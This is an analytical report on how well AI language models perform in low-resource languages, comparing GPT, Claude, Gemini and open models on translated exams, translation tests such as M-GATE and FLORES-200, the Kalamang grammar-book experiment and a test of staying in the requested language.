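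Lugha-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model for African languages from 2025, scored 21.0 on the short version of AfroBench, below the much older Gemma 1.1 7B at 23.5. Its English scores are also very low, including 22.4% on reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%. A model based on Llama can surely read simple English, so the score probably reflects trouble with the test format. These are the only results for Lugha-Llama in the studies discussed here, and they are weak evidence of how much it learned of the African languages.

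Kew and colleagues' experiments help explain why adapting a model with little data disappoints. Post-training in just two or three languages was enough to make a mostly English model answer helpfully in many others, including languages missing from the post-training set. But this worked only for languages that appeared often enough in the pretraining data. Llama 2 stayed poor in Icelandic, Hindi and Greek however many languages they added to post-training. A community with only a few thousand example conversations will therefore get good results in Vietnamese but poor ones in Ewe, which needs more pretraining text.

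Adaptation has worked best on narrow tasks, where small models such as AfroXLMR beat GPT-4o. For general use, the choice of starting model has mattered more. Gemma 2 9B, an unadapted model that Google trained mainly on English, averaged 42.9 on AfroBench, 13 points more than the adapted LLaMAX. All the adapted models above are built on Llama 3 or its successors, and a project that started from Gemma 4 would have much better Swahili, Hausa and Amharic from the outset.

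## Do newer closed models score closer to English on exam questions?

On the exams that developers publish, the gap has shrunk a lot. On a translated version of MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Yoruba score was 64.9% of its English score in late 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 98.5% in November 2026. OpenAI's models also improved, but less steadily. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor in English and Swahili but still scored close to chance in several other African languages. Developers also changed the test settings during this period, which could account for part of the rise.

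### GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares three generations of models on the same questions. OpenAI and outside researchers translated ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, into five African languages and tested each model on about 500 questions per language, without worked examples. The Gemma and Llama results above, from Bayes and colleagues, came from the same collaboration. The table gives scores in percent and gaps from English in percentage points.

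| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gap, GPT-4 | Gap, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 89.7 | 94.8 | | | |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 18.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 28.8 | 75.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 19.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 27.4 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 24.8 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 31.7 | 65.8 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 29.0 |

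The gap with English fell by two thirds in Swahili from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. It grew by 5 to 7 points in Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, because GPT-4 gained 9 points in English and only 3 or 4 in those languages. A score near 30% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so GPT-4's 28.8% in Hausa is hard to distinguish from the 25% expected from guessing.

Amharic's gap fell from 74 points to 62, probably because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to give answers in a form that the marking program could read. It scored 6.1%, far below random guessing. If it had guessed at random, its gap would have been about 55 points, and GPT-4's gap would have been wider in Amharic too.

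GPT-4o then gained 34 to 47 points in the four weak languages, far more than chance could produce. In Swahili it gained 3 points, slightly less than in English. The gap therefore grew from 6.2 to 8.3 points, though sampling error alone could account for that change. GPT-4 had probably already made most of the available progress in Swahili, which has much more text than the other four.

OpenAI does not say what produced the jump. GPT-4o's new tokenizer may have helped with Amharic, which has its own script, but Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet and improved about as much. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same tokenizer, scored only 37.4% in Northern Sotho and 43.8% in Yoruba. More training text in these languages, or a model large enough to make use of it, seems a better explanation than the tokenizer alone.

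GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4, the previous flagship, in all four weak languages, including Hausa (58.5% to 28.8%) and Amharic (42.7% to 27.4%). GPT-4 scored higher only in Swahili (83.5% to 76.9%).

OpenAI's summary of these results gives the rise in Hausa as 6.1% to 71.4%, but those are the Amharic figures in its table. OpenAI also states that GPT-4o narrowed the gap relative to GPT-3.5 Turbo in every language, on both ARC-Easy and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The next table shows that this is right for ARC-Easy but not for TruthfulQA.

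| TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English score (%) | 53.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Gap in Amharic (points) | 27.5 | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| Gap in Hausa | 24.5 | 43.7 | 22.2 |
| Gap in Northern Sotho | 24.3 | 38.4 | 22.3 |
| Gap in Swahili | 13.6 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Gap in Yoruba | 25.3 | 40.0 | 30.3 |

Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o has a slightly wider gap in Swahili and Yoruba and a slightly narrower one in Hausa, Northern Sotho and Amharic, but most of these changes are small enough to be noise. GPT-4 widened the gap in all five languages because its English score rose by 28 points. GPT-4o's English score is almost identical to GPT-4's, so all of the narrowing between those two models came from better answers in the African languages, with gains of 22 points in Hausa, 16 in Northern Sotho, 13 in Amharic, 10 in Yoruba and 2 in Swahili.

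The change since GPT-3.5 Turbo looks better in relative scores than in the gap in points. In Yoruba, the relative score rose from 53% to 63%, although the gap in points grew.

The collaborators also wrote a new reading test, Uhura-Eval, with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. It has no English version, so it can measure progress between models but not the gap with English. GPT-4 scored about 42% in all three languages. GPT-4o scored 59.4% in Hausa and 60.5% in Yoruba, but only 44.2% in Amharic. The Amharic test has just 77 questions, and GPT-4o answered only two more correctly than GPT-4. A gain of 44 points on science questions and almost none on reading is odd, but 77 questions are too few to show whether GPT-4o's Amharic was weaker than its science score suggests.

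### How well a model reproduces a country's opinions

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, compared GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on how closely they matched national survey answers, rather than on exam knowledge. They used 94 questions about political, social and ethical values from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults in dozens of countries. They put each question to the model in one of 21 languages, told it to answer as a citizen of a country where people speak that language, and averaged three runs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the real national average by at least half of that average. For example, if people in a country averaged 4 on a ten-point scale, an answer of 2 or 6 would be an error.

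In this study, as noted earlier, a language's share of websites explained 72% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's error rates and 44% in GPT-4o's. Kazemi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that OpenAI trained GPT-4o with new data and methods. GPT-4o still made more than five times as many errors in the languages with the fewest websites as in those with the most.

They also report that the error rate in low-resource languages fell by 10 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o "when compared with high-resource languages." This figure is the change in the low-resource group minus the change in the high-resource group, so it would be the same if low-resource error rates had fallen by 10 points or if high-resource error rates had risen by 10. GPT-4o was less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo in some high-resource languages, above all for English speakers in the United States, so some of the apparent convergence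 comes from that decline. The decline would also weaken the link between accuracy and web presence, because English has by far the most websites.

The definition of an error adds some noise. When the real average is 2 on a ten-point scale, a model answer of 3 counts as an error, but when the real average is 8, an answer has to be off by 4 to count. Countries whose people tend to choose low numbers will show more errors for that reason alone.

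Swahili and Hindi did better than their share of websites would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suspect this is because English is widespread in Kenya and India. If so, the model may know Kenyan opinion mainly from English text, and the study measures knowledge of countries as much as command of languages. The study is useful evidence that GPT-4o depended less on web text than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o understood low-resource languages better. The science questions measure that understanding more directly.

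### OpenAI's models on translated MMLU

OpenAI first reported MMLU scores in many languages for GPT-4, using machine translation. Kazemi and colleagues quote scores of 85.5% in English and 78.5% in Swahili, a gap of 7 points. For o1 and later models, OpenAI (2024) switched to professional human translations, on which GPT-4o's gap in Swahili is nearly 12 points. The larger gap doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse at Swahili than GPT-4, because the translation changed along with the model.

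The table below uses only the human translations. For GPT-4o, o1 and their small versions, OpenAI published English scores alongside the scores on the translated questions. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* has no English row, so the English scores for the 2025 models come from OpenAI's published test code. The last column shows the relative score in Yoruba.

| Model | Released | Reasoning mode | English | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba | Yoruba, relative |
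|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 88.7 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 70% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 92.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 75.4 | 82% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 93.3 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | No | 82.0 | 65.8 | 61.9 | 45.8 | 56% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 85.2 | 77.3 | 70.2 | 58.1 | 68% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | 86.9 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 73% |
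| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 90.3 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 78% |

The largest gains came between GPT-4o and o1, when scores rose 13 points in Yoruba, 8 in Swahili, 7 in Bengali and under 4 in English. The gap between Yoruba and English fell from 27 points to 17. OpenAI also introduced reasoning with o1.

After that, the large models almost stopped closing the gap with English. From o1 to o3, the gap in Yoruba fell by less than 2 points, while the gaps in Swahili and Bengali each grew by about half a point, which is within the margin of error.

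The small models kept improving. GPT-4o mini scored 36 points lower in Yoruba than in English, while o4-mini, released nine months later, scored about 20 points lower. In Yoruba, o4-mini also beat GPT-4o, the larger and more expensive flagship from the year before, by 9 points.

### The Claude series, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic publishes a similar table and updates it with new models. Since 2025, the table has given relative scores instead of raw ones. The figures below combine four versions: one with raw scores from 2024, two from 2025, and the latest, which includes the models of November 2026.

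| Model | Year | Reasoning mode | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 2024 | Off | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | On | 92.4% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | On | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | On | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | Maximum effort | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | Maximum effort | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
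| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Maximum effort | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | Off | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | On | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | Maximum effort | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is at most 1.5 points below its English score, since no English score can exceed 100%. Haiku 5.5's Yoruba score is at most 13 points below. In 2024, the gaps were 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44 for Haiku.

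Correcting for guessing makes the improvement even larger, because it lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's relative score in Yoruba from 65% to 51% and Haiku 3.5's from 46% to 22%, but would hardly change Fable 5.2's.

Within the mid-priced Sonnet line, the relative score in Yoruba rose from 64.9% for version 3.5 to 76.7% for version 3.7. Sonnet 4 scored 76.4% and also did slightly worse than its predecessor in Swahili. The Yoruba score then rose to 79.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 93.6% for Sonnet 5.5. The progress came in two jumps, with little change through most of 2025, when OpenAI's large models also stalled.

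Languages with more text improved first. By 2025 Haiku had nearly closed the gap in Bengali, rising from 72.9% to 90.4%, but it had gained less than 7 points in Yoruba, which caught up only in 2026. OpenAI's models improved in a similar order. Swahili improved sharply in GPT-4, and Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba did so in GPT-4o.

Small Claude models were also slower to improve than small OpenAI ones. On the same Yoruba translation, with both models reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a relative score of 78% in April 2025, and Haiku 4.5 had 52.7% that October. Whether a small model scored poorly in Yoruba in 2025 therefore depended on the developer.

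### Independent scores for Gemini and Claude

Companies running their own tests can choose settings that suit their models, so a related exam run by an outside company is useful. Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers, runs Global-MMLU-Lite in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Singh and colleagues built this short version of Global-MMLU with 400 questions per language, half of them requiring cultural knowledge, and included only languages in which people had translated or corrected the questions.

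Google's models lead Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 93.2% over all 16 languages, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.2%. Artificial Analysis also ranks models language by language in *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos de IA*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 93 and scores 95 in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 92 and also scores 95 in English. The previous Claude, Opus 4.5, averaged 91. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so they fall between the last two groups in Anthropic's table.

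The average gap from English is small, at 2 or 3 points, but the gap in individual languages could be much larger. Claude Opus 4.1 averages about 96% of its English score over the 15 languages in Anthropic's table, but only 80% in Yoruba. Opus 4.6 averages 92 against 95 in English, or 97%, so its Yoruba gap could still be well over 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfalls in the 15 languages other than English add up to roughly 30 points, which could mean 2 points in each language, or close to zero in most and large gaps in Yoruba and Burmese.

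Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first in Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. With 400 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a narrow lead in one language is weak evidence that a model is better. Leading in all three is stronger evidence, and Gemini also leads in chains of translations through African and South American languages.

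Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.2% on Adelani and colleagues' 2024 knowledge questions, but that result is not directly comparable with these scores because the test covers different languages and fewer subjects.

### How much of the rise could come from the test?

Several things besides the models changed between Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 tables, and other factors make any long series of scores on one exam hard to interpret.

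The most obvious change is in the exam, since Anthropic's earlier tables use OpenAI's professional translations and the latest uses Global-MMLU. This cannot explain the rise in Yoruba, Swahili or Bengali, because Global-MMLU took its questions in those languages from OpenAI's translations. Of the 14 languages in Anthropic's table, only Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish have a different translation in Global-MMLU. If those versions were easier, the four languages would have risen more than the rest. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5, their relative scores rose by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 1.9 for the other seven well-resourced languages, whose questions stayed the same.

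Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the questions behind any one score. In the worst case, where Fable 5.2 would have failed every excluded question in Yoruba and none were excluded in English, its relative score would be 96.8% instead of 98.5%. That 1.7-point difference is small compared with the 18-point rise since Opus 4.1, but it is large enough to make the order of the newest models uncertain, and the differences between 99.2% and 99.6% elsewhere in the table are not meaningful.

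Reasoning is a more plausible explanation, at least for the first jump. The relative score in Yoruba rose by 11.8 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic introduced reasoning, and by 11.9 points from GPT-4o to o1, when OpenAI did. The two companies have different models and training data but got nearly the same gain, so reasoning probably explains most of it. On Bayes and colleagues' science questions in African languages, o1-preview also did much better than GPT-4o.

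It is less clear why thinking longer helps more in Yoruba than in English. A model that reasons at length can translate the question into English and reconsider a word that makes no sense in context. Yoruba scores also have more room to improve. Whatever the reason, people who use the model with reasoning on benefit from the gain, but it does not show that the newer model had learned more Yoruba.

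Reasoning cannot easily explain the second jump, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 already had it on. In 2026 the setting went up to maximum effort. Effort makes little difference on this exam in English. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.8% at low effort and 93.3% at high, and o3-mini scored 84.9% and 86.9%. The effect in Yoruba could be larger, but Haiku gained only 6.6 points there between versions 3.5 and 4.5, when Anthropic both switched reasoning on and changed the model. It then gained 34 points between versions 4.5 and 5.5. Raising the effort is unlikely to have produced five times the gain that came with introducing reasoning.

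Gemini 3 Flash's results support this reading. Without reasoning, it averaged 92.7% on Artificial Analysis' test, half a point above Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning set to high. So by late 2025, a model could do very well on translated exams without extended reasoning, at least on average over 16 languages.

Anthropic's latest table gives Claude's Yoruba scores at maximum effort, the slowest and most expensive way to run the model. People who use a lower setting may see a gap wider than 1.5 points.

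Contamination, where exam questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, is harder to assess. The English MMLU has been public since 2020, and OpenAI published its translations of the test when it released o1. GPT-4o cannot have trained on the translations, because its training data end in October 2023. Models from 2025 and 2026 could have, and those are the years in which scores rose. Anthropic reports no contamination check alongside its table.

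Contamination could work in two ways. A model might have seen the Yoruba questions and learned the answers, in which case its score would be poor evidence of how well it knows Yoruba. Or it might have seen only the English questions and recognised them in translation. Its score would then overstate its knowledge, but it would still have to read Yoruba well enough to make the match. The scores of Haiku 5.5 fit the second possibility, or no contamination, better than the first. They fall in the usual order, with Bengali at 95.4%, Swahili at 94.0% and Yoruba at 87.0%. If the model were reciting memorised answers from OpenAI's files, which have the same questions in every language, there would be less reason for Yoruba to come last.

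This evidence is only indirect, and a test released after a model finished training is a better check. On the translated instructions that Jayakumar and colleagues published in 2026, GPT-5's average gap in Indian languages was only 6 points, which suggests that at least some of the narrowing of the gap on older exams is real. But most of those languages have more text than Yoruba, and following instructions is a different skill from answering exam questions.

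Finally, English scores are close to their maximum. On MMLU they rose from 88.7% for GPT-4o to 93.3% for o3, and the best models now reach about 95% on the short version. Some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, so English scores can't rise much further, and almost any improvement in another language narrows the gap. This helps explain why the gap closed after often growing between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

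The ceiling does not explain why models now answer more Yoruba questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 58.5% correctly in Yoruba and 90.1% in English. If Fable 5.2 is at least as good in English, then it answers at least 88% correctly in Yoruba, about 30 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the alternatives considered here, only contamination could explain much of an increase that large after reasoning was already on, and it would have to be extensive.

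The ceiling does limit how much a small gap proves. MMLU can no longer distinguish a model whose Yoruba is as good as its English from one whose Yoruba is only good enough to answer multiple-choice questions it finds easy. The gap could reappear on a harder exam, and developers have begun to look for one. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (November 2025) presented a new test of Indian languages and culture, citing problems with existing tests of languages other than English.

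## Do newer models translate and write better in low-resource languages?

Newer models translate far better in low-resource languages than 2024 models did. Translation is a more demanding test than MMLU because the model has to produce text in the language. On M-GATE's hardest sentences, GPT-4o averages 0.38 out of 1 in ten low-resource languages, and GPT-5.5, released two years later, averages 0.74. But the gains vary between developers, much of the improvement depends on reasoning mode, and some new releases did worse than the models they replaced. There is less evidence about how well models write when they are not translating.

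### Chatbots and dedicated translation systems

In 2023, dedicated translation systems usually served speakers of small languages better than chatbots did. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, translate 1,012 English sentences from FLORES-200 into 203 other language varieties. They compared it with Meta's NLLB, a dedicated system trained on pairs of translated sentences. On chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account, NLLB did better in 169 of 201 languages (84.1%) and averaged 11.9 points more than ChatGPT.

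ChatGPT's deficit was mostly in low-resource languages. With five sample translations in the prompt, it beat NLLB in 47% of high-resource languages and 6% of low-resource ones. In Santali, an Indian language with its own script, ChatGPT could not produce the script without samples. With five samples, it copied the characters but wrote nonsense.

GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much to run, so the team tested it in only 20 languages, chosen to range from those where ChatGPT did worst against NLLB to those where it did best. The table shows chrF++ scores for some of them.

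| Language | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swati | 6.7 | 24.1 | 43.3 |
| Igbo | 16.3 | 27.7 | 41.4 |
| Hausa | 22.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 |
| Tok Pisin | 39.2 | 49.5 | 41.6 |
| French | 71.3 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Average of 20 languages | 38.1 | 44.6 | 49.9 |

GPT-4 roughly halved ChatGPT's average gap with NLLB in translation, and nearly all of the gain came in languages with less text. This looks better than GPT-4's exam results, which were barely above chance on science questions in Hausa. The difference may be partly because chrF++, the translation metric, gives credit for fragments of words, so a translation can gain many points while remaining hard to understand.

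Robinson and colleagues tested only translation out of English. The English sentences in FLORES-200 come from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in the training data for OpenAI's models, so testing translation into English would have been unfair.

### Claude 3 Opus and unseen text

The problem grew as models trained on more recent web data, because Meta had published the FLORES-200 translations too. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) addressed it in a study of Claude 3 Opus in 36 languages, 21 of them low-resource by the number of sentence pairs available for training. The researchers built a new test from BBC News. They matched English articles with articles in other languages, partly by checking for the same images, kept only those published after Claude's training data ended, and took 100 sentence pairs per language.

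On FLORES-200, Claude beat both NLLB and Google Translate in 58% of languages when translating into English. On the BBC sentences it beat both in 25%, including Yoruba, Kyrgyz, Nepali and Bengali. A check for contamination compared how the systems ranked against each other on the two tests. NLLB and Google Translate performed similarly relative to each other on both. Claude did better against them on FLORES-200 than on the BBC text, by one or two percentage points, which would make sense if it had seen the FLORES-200 translations in training. Claude may also be weaker on news than on Wikipedia text, but the BBC result is safer to rely on either way.

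The BBC test also had a bias. Google did suspiciously well on it when translating out of English, perhaps because BBC staff use Google Translate for first drafts, so the researchers left Google out of that comparison. Against NLLB alone, Claude won in 56% of languages when translating into English and in 33% when translating out of it. Bafna and colleagues found the same pattern inside smaller models, which often found the right meaning but failed to express it in a low-resource language.

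Claude 3 Opus also differed from earlier models in how its performance depended on a language's resources, measured by the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. GPT-4 and seven other models fell further behind NLLB in languages with fewer articles, but Claude showed no significant relationship when translating into English. This is good evidence of progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though the study included only languages that Google Translate and NLLB already supported, which left out the smallest ones.

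The researchers then used Claude's English translations of Yoruba text to train a small model for Yoruba-to-English translation. The small model matched or beat NLLB and Google Translate, and it was much cheaper to run than Claude. A strong closed model can therefore supply some of the labelled data that a language lacks, at least if it already translates from that language well.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

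Gemini 1.5, which Google released in February 2024, suggested a way to handle languages that a model had never learned. Its context window held a million tokens, enough for a whole book. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, a model gets a grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt, then translates between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia. Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long documents. Gemini's developers reported from this test that Gemini 1.5 could learn to translate this way.

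If that worked because the model studied the grammar, it would matter for thousands of languages, because more than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, and few have much else. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested this by splitting the book into its translated example sentences and word pairs, which were less than a fifth of the text, and its grammatical explanations. They gave these to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper version of the model, and asked it to translate 100 sentences. The table shows its chrF++ scores.

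| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences, cleaned up, with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Example sentences picked to match the words being translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

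Almost all of the benefit came from the examples. On their own, they did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the book scored 3.6 points higher, but cleaning up the examples and adding glosses (a literal translation under each word) cut the lead to 0.7. A prompt of about 800 words with well-chosen examples scored higher than the whole book into Kalamang and came within a point of it into English.

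Aycock and colleagues think the score depends mainly on vocabulary. When they plotted each prompt's score against the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, the prompts fell close to a straight line. The explanations helped only to the extent that they contained useful words.

They got similar results in two languages where Gemini already had some ability. In Guarani, the whole grammar book lowered the score for translation from English from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone left it nearly unchanged at 25.8. In Nepali, nothing made much difference. They also trained a small version of NLLB on the Kalamang examples for an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, about 6 points below Gemini.

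Grammatical information did not improve Gemini's translations, but it did help the model spot scrambled Kalamang sentences. Gemini did best at this when the prompt combined the examples with a structured description of the language's features, such as its word order.

The Kalamang results are therefore good evidence that a model can pick up vocabulary and patterns from its prompt, but weak evidence that it can learn a language by studying rules. The result might not hold for current models, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model without a reasoning mode, and reasoning should help a model work through an explanation before applying it. A score of 34 is also low, about what GPT-4 scored in Kurmanji Kurdish in 2023, and the researchers could not find Kalamang speakers to judge the translations.

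### Two years of releases on one test

Studies from different years give only a rough trend, because they use different sentences and metrics. M-GATE gives a more precise one, because Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 on the same round-trip translations. Its sentences are private and it has no reference translations, so models have much less to memorise than with FLORES-200.

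In a plot of each model's average score at its best setting against its release date, the trend line rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the ten low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in the high-resource ones. The gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource languages.

Burkert and colleagues caution that each point is a different model, so the line describes the whole field rather than any one developer's progress. They also note that only three of the models date from before 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The last two average 0.28 and 0.23 in the low-resource languages, so a different choice of 2024 models could have moved the start of the line a good deal.

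Part of the convergence is also a ceiling effect, since high-resource scores had little room to rise. One way to allow for this is to compare the proportional drop in each group's distance from a perfect score of 1. That distance fell by about a quarter in low-resource languages, from 0.67 to 0.49, and by about a sixth in high-resource languages, from 0.18 to 0.15. Low-resource languages still improved more, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gains suggest. If the highest achievable score is a little below 1, the two proportions are even closer.

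Comparing models from a single developer is cleaner, so the table lists OpenAI's main models in order of release, first without reasoning and then with it. The last column is the average over all ten low-resource languages.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Maltese | Kinyarwanda | Tigrinya | Quechua | Fijian | Dzongkha | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
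| GPT-4.1 | Off | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | On | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
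| GPT-5.4 | High | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Without reasoning, OpenAI's models made almost no progress for the first year and a half. Then, with GPT-5.2, scores in Tigrinya and Dzongkha rose from near zero to about half the maximum. OpenAI's tokenizer remains inefficient in both scripts, so the improvement probably came from more or better training text. The models were already strong in Maltese in 2024 and had less to gain there, and they improved only slowly in Kinyarwanda.

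Across OpenAI's series of models, the gap between high- and low-resource languages fell by about two thirds, from 0.45 for GPT-4o to about 0.15 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning. GPT-4o averages 0.83 in high-resource languages and about 0.38 in low-resource ones.

Google's scores rose more gradually because they started higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from mid-2025, already averaged 0.63 in the low-resource group, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 0.67. Anthropic's scores fell before rising again. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.68, but its successor, Opus 4.7, averages 0.61 and does worse in all ten languages. Opus 4.8 recovered slightly to 0.63, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 0.73.

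### What reasoning adds

Burkert and colleagues compared 27 reasoning settings, each with the same model without reasoning. Translation scores improved in all 27, by 0.05 on average. The results are not all independent, because some models were tested at both medium and high effort.

Reasoning can help much more in low-resource languages. For GPT-5.4, high reasoning adds 0.17 in the low-resource group and about 0.04 in the high-resource group. Reasoning also helped more in Yoruba than in English on the exams. A model that reasons can try several wordings and check each one against the original.

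Reasoning cannot make up for a model's lack of knowledge of a language. Claude Haiku 4.5 gains slightly from reasoning across all 29 languages, but its average in the low-resource group falls from 0.31 to 0.28. With reasoning, Mistral Medium 3.5 improves from 0.40 to 0.56 in Maltese, which it already knew to some extent, but stays at 0.02 in Tigrinya.

Reasoning also helps explain why some new models did worse. GPT-5.1 scored far below GPT-5 in the test, but GPT-5 reasons by default and GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 0.59 and 0.58 with reasoning off, so most of the drop from 4.6 to 4.7 seems to come from Opus 4.7 gaining less when it reasons, and its Guarani is probably not much worse.

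Better translation tends to cost more because developers charge for the text a model generates while reasoning. The rank correlation between the cost of a run and its translation score was 0.71 across all 82 model settings in M-GATE. One exception was the most expensive run, by Mistral Medium 3.5 with high reasoning, which cost about $141 and averaged only 0.56 over the 29 languages.

### Staying in the requested language

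A model asked to write a letter or a story in Fijian has no source text to follow, unlike in a round-trip translation. It has to find the words itself, and it may switch into another language. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4o answered in the right language 96 to 98% of the time on the Language Confusion Benchmark, an earlier test of this problem.

They had five newer models write longer texts in 141 languages, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice. GlotLID, an automatic language detector, then checked whether each text was in the requested language. The table compares the results for the two lowest resource classes with the languages each model claimed to support in the 20 runs described earlier. A language counts as confirmed if GlotLID identified the model's sentence as being in that language.

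| Model | Listed at least once | Listed and confirmed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times | In the right language, class 0 | In the right language, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 | 76.5% | 71.3% |

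A model's own list of languages was a poor guide to what it could write. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the fewest languages and did best, while GPT-5.4 named more than ten times as many and did worse in class 0. Models also left out languages they could translate. Claude Opus 4.6 did not name Albanian but translated an Albanian sentence correctly. Llama 4 Maverick responded that it did not know Welsh, then translated a Welsh question. Both sentences were only a few words long, so translating them shows only some knowledge of each language.

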